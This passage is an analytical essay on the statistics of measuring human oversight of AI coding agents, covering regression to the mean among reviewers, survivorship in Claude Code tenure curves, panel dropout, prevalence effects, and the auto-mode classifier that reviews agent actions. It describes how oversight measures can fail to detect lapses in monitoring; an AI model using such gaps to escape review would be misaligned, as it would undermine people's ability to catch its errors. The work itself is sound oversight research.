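The 28% of reviewers whose approval rate fell may not have become stricter either. If every reviewer's true approval rate had risen by 6 points, noise with a standard deviation of 23 points would still make the measured rate fall for about 40% of them (ignoring ties).

Noise does not explain the average individual shift of 6.1 points, because it mostly cancels out over 400 people, leaving a standard error of about 1.3 points (0.25 divided by the square root of 400). Regression to the mean does not explain it either. Yu and colleagues selected people for having at least 10 reviews, not for a low early approval rate, so those who started below their own long-run rate should roughly balance those who started above it. Some people may have given up on agents after an unlucky run of bad pull requests and never reached 10 reviews, but the remaining group would then have had better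 early luck than average, and its approval rate should fall.

We can therefore be fairly confident that the group changed, but we know little about any one member. This is a problem because Yu and colleagues recommend, among other things, showing reviewers dashboards of their own approval trends, and for most people the trend would be largely noise.

A multilevel model handles this better. It estimates how much reviewers truly differ, then pulls each person's estimate towards the group average in proportion to the noise in their record. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it follows the same logic as the formula above. The reviewer whose approval rate rose by 31 points was 25 points above her group's average rise of 6. If chance accounts for 84% of the variation, the model keeps only 16% of that gap and estimates her true rise at about 10 points. If chance accounts for 60%, the estimate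 is about 16. If she had shown the same rise over 100 reviews, the estimate would be between 19 and 26 points, because her record would be much less noisy.

### Approvals and comments from the same reviews

Yu and colleagues base much of their case for habituation on the link between approving more and commenting less, but that link may partly follow from how reviews work. Across reviewers, the correlation between the shift in approval rate and the shift in inline comments per review was −0.556, but both shifts come from the same reviews. Reviewers normally request changes or leave a plain comment because they have something to say, whereas an approval needs no comments. If the later half of a reviewer's history happens to contain more approvals, it will therefore tend to contain fewer comments too.

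An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that nobody changes, and that approving reviews average 0.2 inline comments while other reviews average 1.2. If a third of reviews are approvals, the overall average is 0.87 comments per review, within the range Yu and colleagues observed. Each chance rise of 10 percentage points in a person's approval rate then lowers their comment average by 0.1. If comments otherwise occur independently (a Poisson distribution), the correlation between shifts in approval rate and shifts in comment average is about −0.45 for people with 17 reviews. Real comments tend to come in bursts, which would weaken the correlation, to about −0.28 if the variance of comment counts were three times as large.

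The example explains only part of the fall in comments among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points. If the shifts follow a normal curve, these reviewers' approval rate would rise by about 29 points on average, which would lower their comments by 0.29 per review. The actual fall was 0.48. Approvals may carry even fewer comments than the example assumes, or these reviewers may really have commented less for a given verdict. The correlation of −0.556 is consistent with both explanations.

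Researchers could test for this using the reviews themselves. They could compare early and late comments within each verdict, for example by checking whether requests for changes carried fewer comments as reviewers gained experience. They could also split each person's pull requests at random into two sets, then measure the shift in approval in one and the shift in commenting in the other. Chance variation in one set should then not carry over to the other. The split has to be by pull request rather than by review, because a comment and the approval that follows it belong to the same thread.

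### Audits triggered by approval streaks

Yu and colleagues also recommend a "streak audit", in which a team flags a reviewer's long run of consecutive approvals for a second inspection. Because of regression to the mean, such an audit would seem to work even if it had no effect.

Imagine 1,000 reviewers, of whom 800 approve 30% of the time and 200 approve 70% of the time. The team flags anyone who approves five in a row. The chance of this is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24%, for the first type and 16.8% for the second, so the team flags about 2 people from the larger group and 34 from the smaller one. Their approval rate over the five reviews that triggered the audit was 100% by definition. Over their next reviews it will be about 68%, whatever the auditors do. A manager who compares the two figures will credit the audit with a fall of 32 points. (The rule is still quite good at finding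 lenient reviewers. It is the before-and-after comparison that misleads.)

Medicine has long had the same problem. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, describe how people wrongly credit a treatment with a change that comes from chance. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes the same error in evaluations of health programmes without an equivalent comparison group, and suggests looking at periods when no programme was running. A software team could do this before it audits anyone, by applying the streak rule to last year's reviews and measuring how far approval fell afterwards.

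Using separate periods for selection and baseline also removes most of the false effect. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking two baseline measurements, preferably on different occasions, and using one to select people and the other in the analysis. In the example, the team could flag people based on their March reviews, use April as the baseline and begin the audits in May. The approval rate would already be about 68% in April, so audits that had no effect would not appear to have one. The agent could still change between April and May, though, which might change the approval rate.

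Randomly assigning the flagged reviewers deals with both problems. The team audits half of them, chosen by lottery, and leaves the other half alone. Both halves regress by the same amount on average and receive the same new versions of the agent, so any difference between them beyond chance is an effect of the audit. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, which gives guidance for trials of pain treatments, adds that researchers can first group people by their baseline values and then randomise within each group. Here, that would keep the two halves similar in initial leniency. But with 18 people in each half and 20 later reviews per person, a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be chance, so a small team would need to run the trial for a long time.

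### Store managers who moved apart

Regression to the mean pulls people towards the average, so a study in which people move apart might seem safe from it. In *Find the Good. Seek the Unity* (MIS Quarterly, 2025), Liu, Yue, Leung and Zhang studied 875 store managers who could delegate decisions to an AI system. They report a potential polarisation, in which managers who recognised the system's capability delegated more over time while others reduced its role. If the managers did polarise, repetition alone can't explain how they changed, because we would expect it to push them all in the same direction.

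The managers' records are far longer than the GitHub reviewers'. According to City University of Hong Kong, the project collected daily delegation decisions from 1,006 managers between January 2017 and September 2019, and the AI system arrived in March 2018. If days were independent, the delegation rate of someone who made 500 decisions and delegated half of them would differ by chance between the two halves of the record with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

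Liu and colleagues analysed the decisions with a hidden Markov model. A model of this kind assumes that on each day a manager is in one of a few states that nobody observes directly, such as high or low willingness to delegate. Two sets of probabilities describe what happens:

$$\phi_{y|u} = \Pr(Y_t = y \mid U_t = u), \qquad \pi_{v|u} = \Pr(U_t = v \mid U_{t-1} = u)$$

A latent Markov model uses the chance that a manager in state $u$ makes decision $y$ and the chance that a manager moves from state $u$ to state $v$ overnight. *An overview of latent Markov models for longitudinal categorical data* (Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni, 2010) traces the approach to a 1955 thesis by Wiggins, who treated each observed switch as a mixture of true change and measurement error. Suppose managers delegate on 80% of days in the high state and 20% in the low state, and have a 2% chance of changing state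 each night. Their decisions will differ from the previous day's about 33% of the time, but only 4% of those switches will coincide with a change of state. The model therefore discounts most day-to-day variation, unlike a raw count of switches.

A hidden Markov model is less good at distinguishing a manager who changed from one who was always different. Bartolucci and colleagues explain that the basic version gives everybody the same probabilities. A manager who has distrusted the system from the first day can then appear only as someone who started in the low state and happened to stay there. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated data with lasting differences between individuals, among other complications, and found that a model that ignores such structure often uses extra states to "mop up" what it leaves out. Standard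 criteria for choosing the number of states then favour too many. Some of the states may therefore represent permanent types of people rather than moods that people enter and leave. Extensions of the model address this by giving each person a random effect, a lasting tendency of their own.

Polarisation can also be an artefact of how researchers form the groups. Kelly and Price (2005) recount how Secrist concluded in 1933 that all companies were converging on mediocrity, when he was seeing regression to the mean. Regression to the mean also works backwards in time. Suppose the average manager delegates half the time, nobody changes, and $r$ is 0.5. Managers selected for delegating 80% or 20% of the time in the final month will have averaged 65% and 35% in the first month, so the two groups will seem to have moved apart. Researchers who use a hidden Markov model can cause the same problem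 if they sort managers by their final state and then trace their histories back.

Two checks would avoid this problem. The first is to sort managers by their first few months with the system, skip a month, and see whether the groups move further apart afterwards. Regression to the mean would instead pull the groups closer together. The second, which needs no groups, is to see whether the variance in monthly delegation rates across managers grows over time. It should grow if managers are really polarising, whereas lasting differences plus a constant amount of noise would leave it flat.

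## Claude Code users by length of experience, and the users who left

The studies of GitHub reviewers and store managers had a record for each person, so researchers could compare people with their own earlier behaviour. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers far more people. It plots how users oversee Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against the number of sessions they had completed. By contrast with the earlier studies, each point on this tenure curve is an average over everyone who reached that number of sessions, and later points include fewer people.

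At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions unless they changed the settings. Anthropic calls turning off all the prompts "full auto-approval". People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

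Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, whereas experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

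Anthropic also warns that the default settings may explain part of the shift. Everyone started with manual approval, so the use of auto-approval could only go up. A developer who wanted auto-approval on the first day but found the setting after 40 sessions looks the same in the data as one whose trust grew over 40 sessions. Anthropic thinks the gradual slope suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but a smooth average can also come from people who each turn on auto-approval once, at different times. Turning it on also isn't habituation in the strict sense, because the person no longer has prompts to respond to, although they may well have turned the prompts off because they were tired of them.

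### What the extra interruptions measure

Interruptions per turn can rise because turns get longer. In a later sample of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction led to about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and about 12 in an expert's. If every user had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, about 5% of 5-action turns would end in an interruption, compared with almost 9% of 9-action turns. Expertise in a task is not the same as tenure, so this is only an illustration. Interruptions per action, or per minute of the agent's work, would be better evidence of monitoring than interruptions per turn.

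Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. Users were adding technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. These figures don't measure what share of errors experienced users catch, even if those users do monitor more actively. The trend also isn't universal, since interventions per session fell among Anthropic's own staff.

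### Who gets to 750 sessions

The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five every day. Someone who opened Claude Code once each working day would have reached about 110, and someone who signed up on New Year's Day would have needed almost 16 a day to reach 750. The right end of the curves therefore includes only very heavy users. Some of them probably ran several sessions at once, which makes it impractical to approve every step.

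Some people never reached that end because they gave up on the agent, which is survivorship in the usual sense. Others were still using it, but too slowly to have got that far. In both cases the average can rise without anybody changing. Suppose that 9,000 light users always auto-approve 17% of their sessions and 1,000 heavy users always auto-approve 45%:

| Sessions completed | Light users who got this far | Heavy users who got this far | Average auto-approval |
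|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 200 | 950 | 950 | 31% |
| 750 | 150 | 850 | 41% |

As the mix shifts from 90% light users to 85% heavy users, the average doubles, as it does in Anthropic's data. The same shift would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns if light users always interrupted 4.5% of turns and heavy users 9.8%.

More generally, let $w_g(s)$ be group $g$'s share of the people who reach session $s$, and let $a_g(s)$ be that group's auto-approval rate at that point. The rise in the average $\bar a$ has two parts:

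$$\bar a(750)-\bar a(10)=\sum_g w_g(750)\,\bigl[a_g(750)-a_g(10)\bigr]+\sum_g \bigl[w_g(750)-w_g(10)\bigr]\,a_g(10)$$

The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the change due to a shift in the mix of groups. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 21 points. The published curves show only the total of the two.

The real curve must reflect some change in individual users' behavior, because every user with auto-approval switched it on at some point. But if most heavy users did so within their first few sessions, the rise from 50 to 750 sessions could still come mostly from a change in which users remain.

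Anthropic could check whether users auto-approve more as they gain experience by looking up the first 50 sessions of those who reached 750. If these users were already auto-approving about 40% of sessions then, the higher rate among experienced users mostly reflects who stayed. If they were auto-approving 20%, their behavior changed over time.

Even then, something other than experience might have changed them. Users could reach a 750th session only late in the five months, while tenth sessions happened throughout, and the work was changing over that time. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. That sample has about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 per person, so it can't show whether individuals changed their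 work or new people brought different work.

### Longer-standing users who hand over less

Anthropic's figures for its chatbot show the opposite pattern. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were much less likely to hand a task over to Claude ("directive" use) and more likely to work on it with Claude in several rounds. Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users would automate more.

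These results don't necessarily conflict with the Claude Code curves, because the two cover different products and people. Everyone on the Claude Code curves had signed up within the previous five months, so by the Economic Index's definition they were all low-tenure users, even those with 750 sessions.

Using data from a single week rules out the arrival of newer models between the early and late measurements. But on a fixed date, the start date determines tenure, so the data can't separate the effects of six months of use from differences in the kind of person who signed up before August 2025.

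Anthropic concedes the point about cohorts and acknowledges "an inherent survivorship bias", since people who signed up a year earlier and then gave up are not in the sample. This bias matters for the finding that longer-standing users had more successful conversations, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 5 percentage points. It shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points with further controls for the model, the country and the type of use.

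Anthropic argues that these controls rule out simple versions of the problem, such as longer-standing users bringing different tasks. They do, but they don't account for people leaving. Suppose half of all newcomers explain themselves well and succeed in 80% of their conversations, while the other half succeed in 60% on the same tasks, so the average is 70%. If three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second still use Claude Code after six months, the average among them is 75%. This produces the whole 5-point gap even though nobody has learned anything, and comparing people on the same tasks would not shrink it.

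Some people probably stop using Claude Code because their sessions keep failing. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that novices gave up without a line of code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Repeated failure gives someone less reason to come back, although abandoning a session isn't the same as abandoning the product.

For oversight, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Careful users may leave because checking everything takes so long that the agent saves them no time, which would make the remaining users look lax. The remaining users would instead look careful if careless users left after the agent wrecked something they hadn't checked.

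### A panel with a record of the people who left

A panel survey can partly address this if researchers question everyone before anyone leaves. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports on a US panel surveyed six times, about two months apart, between late 2024 and mid-2025. The first wave had 1,007 participants and the sixth had 434. They rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI system, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions. These ratings measure attitudes to delegation, so they don't show whether anyone checked an agent's work less.

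If all 434 people in the sixth wave also took part in the first, 573 people (57%) had left by the sixth. Researchers can compare the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those who stayed. Suppose that willingness to delegate in the first wave averaged 3.2 out of 5 among those who stayed and 2.8 among those who left. The overall first-wave average would be 2.97. If everyone who stayed gave the same answer in both waves, the average would still rise by 0.23.

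Surveys and product logs also lose people for different reasons. Someone who gives up Claude Code disappears from its logs but can keep answering a survey. *Database API reference*, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's codebook for the panel, lists separate measures for users and non-users of AI, so someone who tried AI, disliked it and stopped could stay in the panel and report that.

Ehrhardt uses within-person comparisons, but these can't detect a change that made someone leave the study. If a participant's trust collapses in the fifth month and they ignore the next questionnaire, the collapse never enters the data.

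### Cohorts, weights and bounds

One remedy is to fix the list of people at the start. An analyst could take everyone who signed up for Claude Code in October and report each month how many are still active and what they do. Sorting them by how heavily they used the agent in their first two weeks would separate light users from heavy ones before many had left. The analyst could also follow only those who stayed to the end, which would show how individuals changed, but only the sort of people who stay. In a single cohort, the effect of a new model still looks like an effect of experience.

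Companies can track the same people over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) did this with employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but it did not track their oversight of AI.

Weighting instead counts the remaining users more heavily so that they also represent those who left. Suppose that 600 careful users review 70% of the agent's actions, 400 relaxed users review 30%, and none of them changes how much they review. The average is 54%. A year later, only 200 of the careful users and 300 of the relaxed users remain, so the average has dropped to 46%. Each remaining careful user represents 3 people from the original group, and each remaining relaxed user represents 1.33. With those weights, the average is 54% again.

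With several waves, the weight is one divided by the probability of having stayed through all of them:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=2}^{6}\frac{1}{\Pr(i \text{ stays at wave } t \mid i \text{ stayed until } t-1,\ i\text{'s earlier answers})}$$

The number of participants fell from 1,007 to 434 in five steps. On average, about 85% stayed at each step, and a typical participant in the last wave would represent 2.3 people from the first.

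Weighting by earlier answers assumes that people who left would have gone on to answer like people who stayed and had given the same earlier answers. This assumption fails if careful users left because they had grown tired of checking since the last questionnaire, or if the questionnaire missed the reasons for leaving. *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, 2026) reports that Ehrhardt's thesis found that trust alone does not determine whether people use AI or leave decisions to it. Weights based only on trust would therefore correct poorly for people who stop using a product.

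Weighting also requires that the remaining users include someone similar to each person who left. In the Claude Code example, only 150 of 9,000 light users reached 750 sessions, so each would have to represent 60 people. Someone who opened the agent once a day could not have reached 750 sessions by February, so weighting cannot correct for the absence of such users.

Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about why people left. The analyst fills in all the missing answers with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. Suppose that in the first wave 45% of Ehrhardt's 1,007 participants were willing to let AI make a certain decision, and that in the sixth wave 60% of the remaining 434 (260 people) were willing. If none of the 573 missing people would have said yes in the sixth wave, the true figure is 260 out of 1,007, or 26%. If all of them would have, it is 833 out of 1,007, or 83%.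 So willingness may have fallen or risen sharply from 45%.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who left, here 57 points, so a larger panel with the same dropout would not narrow it. Even if all 434 people who stayed had said yes, the lower bound would be 43%, still below the starting figure of 45%. With 60% of those who stayed saying yes, the bounds could show a rise only if fewer than a quarter of participants had left.

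Analysts can get a more useful answer by calculating how different the people who left would have to be to overturn the result. Here, 60% of those who stayed said yes, and willingness rose overall as long as more than 34% of those who left would have done the same. The first-wave answers of those who left would help readers judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

Bounds also mean something different for a product log than for a survey, because someone who stops answering a survey still has an opinion, but there is no 750th session for a person who quit Claude Code after 30. The analyst has to decide whether to study people who keep using agents or to estimate what everyone would do if they had to keep using them. Data on voluntary users mostly answer the first question, but an employer that requires all its staff to use an agent would need an answer to the second.

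### The new default in August 2026

All these methods assume that the outcome means the same thing throughout. For Claude Code, that stopped being true on 14 August 2026, when new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to run in auto mode by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. People who had set another default might get a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for those who had pinned one. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

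Anyone extending the February curve past August has to decide whether auto mode counts as auto-approval. If it does, and 90% of newcomers keep the new default, auto-approval would jump from 20% to 90% among newcomers. If the new default also switches half of the experienced users who were still approving by hand, because they had never set a default themselves, auto-approval would rise from 41% to about 70% at 750 sessions. The curve would then slope downwards, as if experience made people stricter. Comparing each user's sessions over time doesn't help, because many users would seem to give up manual approval on the same day.

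If auto mode does not count, the series covers only sessions with no checks on most actions, which made up 25% of interactive sessions in Anthropic's August figures. That share would probably fall after the change, because people who used to turn off the prompts out of annoyance would have less reason to. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists six modes. For example, one allows file edits but requires approval for most other commands, and another allows everything subject to the classifier. A usable series would have to record each mode separately.

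The prompts were already changing before August. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These rules stay in force until someone removes them, so a user can see fewer prompts over time without making any new decision.

This makes Anthropic's published approval rates hard to interpret. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93% in March, and the rate was 97% in August. The refusal rate had more than halved, which fits either habituation or a better agent. The new rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they mostly remove routine requests that people would have approved. Neither figure is based on a fixed group of people or a fixed set of prompts.

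The approval requests that remain in auto mode are even less typical. Anthropic says that Claude Code goes back to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Many of the requests that reach a person therefore come from sessions in which the classifier has already blocked several actions. Users who refuse more requests than they did in July may just be seeing worse ones.

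The change allowed one useful comparison because it reached users at different times. Enterprise and API customers kept the old default at first. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginner's guide (timwei, 2026), dates the extension to all plans to an update on 25 September. For about six weeks, a person's plan largely determined which default they had. Researchers could compare how interruptions changed in the two groups, assuming that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel and that few companies switched early. This would estimate the effect of the default, not of repetition. To study repetition across August, researchers would need people whose permission mode stayed the same throughout, and many of those people had deliberately pinned it.

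## Fewer interventions at Anthropic while the agent improved

The models behind Claude Code change every few months, and a better agent gives people less to correct. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this to mean that staff were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results while needing to step in less.

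The intervention figure is an average over all sessions, but the success rate covers only the most difficult of four categories. Anthropic also didn't publish the success rate itself, only that it doubled, so we can't tell how much of the 39% fall in interventions came from the agent failing less often. If success doubled from 28% to 56%, failures also fell by 39%, and staff intervened as often per failure as before. If it doubled from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and staff intervened much less often per failure.

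Anthropic had Claude judge whether each session succeeded, and this judgement may depend on how the user behaved. In its later study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic counted a user's objections to the output as evidence of failure, alongside errors and failed tests. If the internal figures used a similar rule, employees who stopped noticing mistakes would have raised the success rate and lowered the number of interventions. Inattention probably couldn't double the success rate by itself, but the success rate and the number of interventions are less independent than they look.

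### Two ways to reach 94% approval

Approval rates have the same ambiguity in a simpler form. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's submissions that contain an error, and $H$ the detection rate. If people never reject correct work, the approval rate is

$$A = 1 - pH$$

Suppose the agent makes an error in 20% of submissions and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Halving either number has the same effect on approvals:

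| | Error rate | Detection rate | Approval rate | Submissions with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60% | 88% | 8% |
| Better agent | 10% | 60% | 94% | 4% |
| Less attentive reviewers | 20% | 30% | 94% | 14% |

Anyone who sees only the approval rate can't tell whether missed errors have halved or nearly doubled. The two cases are almost as hard to tell apart if reviewers also reject 5% of correct work, because approval then rises from 84% to 89.5% with the better agent and to 90% with the less attentive reviewers.

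A second measurement, the share of approved submissions that contain an error, can distinguish the two cases. It is 4.3% if the agent improved and 14.9% if the reviewers became less attentive. Software teams can roughly estimate it from the code they later revert or repair.

However, reviewers can become less careful without the revert rate changing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment, while reverts and later fixes stayed flat. In the example above, 9.1% of approved submissions contain an error at the start. If that share stays at 9.1% while approval rises to 94%, the agent's error rate must have fallen to 14.5% and the reviewers' detection rate to 41%. The agent would have improved and the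 reviewers would have become less careful, and the two changes would have cancelled out. Automated review at the software company also grew until it covered more pull requests than human review, so it may have caught some of what people missed.

### When checking pays

A lower detection rate isn't necessarily a mistake. Checking pays only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of looking. If an error costs $L$ and a check costs $c$, the condition is

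$$pHL > c$$

In the earlier example, where a 2-minute check catches 80% of errors and each miss wastes an hour, the threshold is an error rate of about 1 in 24. If a miss would instead destroy a 40-hour week of work, the threshold is 1 in 960. The same developer can therefore be right to read every command that deletes files and to approve formatting changes without reading them.

People also choose how long to look. Suppose that every extra minute of reading finds the same fraction of the errors that remain, so that detection after $t$ minutes is

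$$H(t) = 1 - \exp(-t/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ sets how slowly errors come to light. The reader wants to maximise $pL\,H(t) - t$, the expected saving minus the time spent. The best stopping point is where $\exp(-t/\tau) = \tau/(pL)$, provided that $pL$ is greater than $\tau$. The share of submissions with a missed error is then $p$ times that quantity, or $\tau/L$, which does not depend on the agent's error rate at all. With $\tau$ at 2 minutes and $L$ at an hour:

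| Agent's error rate | Best reading time | Detection rate | Submissions with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 minutes | 83% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 2.2 minutes | 67% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.8 minutes | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2% | none | 0% | 2.0% |

As the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, this ideal reviewer's detection rate drops from 83% to 33%. Just as many errors get through as before, so the whole benefit of the better agent is time saved. Even a perfectly measured fall in the detection rate can therefore reflect good calibration.

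Whether it is good for anyone else depends on who bears the loss from errors. Using the table's figures, a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss would not find it worth reading anything, even when the agent's error rate is 20%. At that rate, she would let through six times as many errors as a reviewer who bears all of it.

Before their laboratory study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and the answers suggest that people weigh several factors when deciding how much to check its output. Participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, when the task didn't interest them or when they were confident in the AI. One participant said they would not directly use its output if a task was "high-priority or high-value".

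Other participants described something less deliberate. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another knew they weren't reading the output and called this a problem of discipline, which is not how someone would usually describe a sensible way to save time. The interviewers had asked people to recall times when they accepted output without careful evaluation and to say what had contributed, and people explaining a lapse afterwards may give a better reason than they had at the time.

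### Relaxing too much

Calibration requires a reasonable estimate of the agent's error rate, which may be hard to get. Participants in the laboratory study missed most of the silent defects in the first round, but seeing those results barely changed their confidence. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

The problem is worse at work because people there mostly learn about only the errors they catch. Someone who catches 60% of the errors from an agent with a 20% error rate finds errors in only 12% of submissions. If she treats 12% as the true rate, she will check too little and then catch even fewer errors.

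This can turn into a spiral. Suppose the reviewer in the table starts with the ideal detection rate of 67%, and her agent's error rate stays at 10%. She notices errors in 6.7% of submissions, takes that as the agent's error rate, and reads only as long as that rate would justify, so her detection rate falls to 50%. She then notices errors in 5% of submissions and cuts her reading again, which lowers her detection rate to 33%. Now she notices errors in only 3.3% of submissions, and reading no longer seems worth the time.

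With the worse agent, whose error rate is 20%, the same reviewer would settle at a detection rate of about 79%, because she would keep finding errors. She would miss errors in about 4% of submissions, compared with 10% once she has stopped reading the better agent's work. So improving the agent can lead to more missed errors, even without habituation. Errors that surface later, for example in a customer's bug report, would slow or stop the decline in her reading.

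### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even someone who keeps looking may find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

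Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that volunteers might have seen the rare targets but pressed the "no" key too fast. Most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers.

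The effect also appears among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases showed cancer.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in the criterion, $c$ in signal detection theory, and not to a loss of sensitivity. People want more evidence before they report something rare, and up to a point they should. Take a reviewer with a $d'$ of 1.68 who catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 20% of correct work, and suppose this is the best balance when the agent's error rate is 20%. If the error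 rate halves, the best criterion rises by

$$\Delta c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.8/0.2}\right) \approx 0.48$$

Her detection rate then falls to 64% and her false-alarm rate to 9%, although she can tell good work from bad exactly as well as before.

Reading code differs from searching an image for a few seconds, and a programmer can run tests. But if anything similar happens in code review, it is a problem for studies that use planted errors. Suppose researchers plant an error in 1% of submissions throughout a year in which the agent's own error rate falls from 20% to 2%. Reviewers go from meeting an error in about one submission in five to about one in 33, so by the end of the year they may catch fewer of the planted errors purely because errors have become rare.

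Planting many errors creates the opposite problem. Four of the six tasks in the laboratory study contained a defect, and one participant said that failing a first-round task "made me think there might be a trap". People would probably catch fewer silent defects in ordinary work, where most submissions are fine.

### Model releases as natural experiments

A new model is released on a particular date, whereas habituation should build up gradually with use. In principle, a sudden change in people's behaviour at a release should be due to the change in the agent, and a gradual change between releases should be due to users getting used to it.

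The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. If more capable models were the only cause, Anthropic would expect sharp jumps when they were released, but the rise was smooth. The company suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

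The smoothness is weak evidence, because users don't all switch on the day of a release. Suppose each new model adds 10 minutes to a user's long turns, a tenth of users switch to it each week, and another model comes out every ten weeks. The average long turn then gets 1 minute longer every week, with no jump, even though nobody's trust has changed. He and colleagues found that uptake at their company lagged behind releases. Of the three major releases they list, only Opus 4.5, in November, came well inside the period Anthropic's curve covers, so there were few chances to see a jump.

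The number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, while the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the users became more varied and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If newcomers accounted for half of all turns and never produced a long one, the one-in-1,000 turn overall would be a one-in-500 turn among existing users, and so shorter than their own one-in-1,000 turn. An influx of new users in the autumn could have hidden a jump in turn length in the same way.

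A sudden withdrawal avoids the problem of gradual uptake. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of the Fable 5 users' pull requests that named the model fell from 82% to under 1%, then recovered to only 27% after access returned. Hua compared periods of access for the whole group, so the estimate does not depend on which developers chose to go back.

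Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Yet the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary upgrades, the merge rate of developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

This doesn't show that people approve the same amount however good the agent is. Projects were already merging about 93% of these developers' pull requests within seven days. Even if losing Fable 5 had raised the unmerged share, about 7%, by more than half, the merge rate would have fallen by only about 4 points, which is within the interval. Merging is also weak evidence of independent review here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval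 from another account.

Automated tests measure the agent's work in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests with a failed check changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older models could already do. If so, a higher benchmark score doesn't imply a lower error rate in the work people review, and researchers can't use the score to fill in $p$ in the approval formula.

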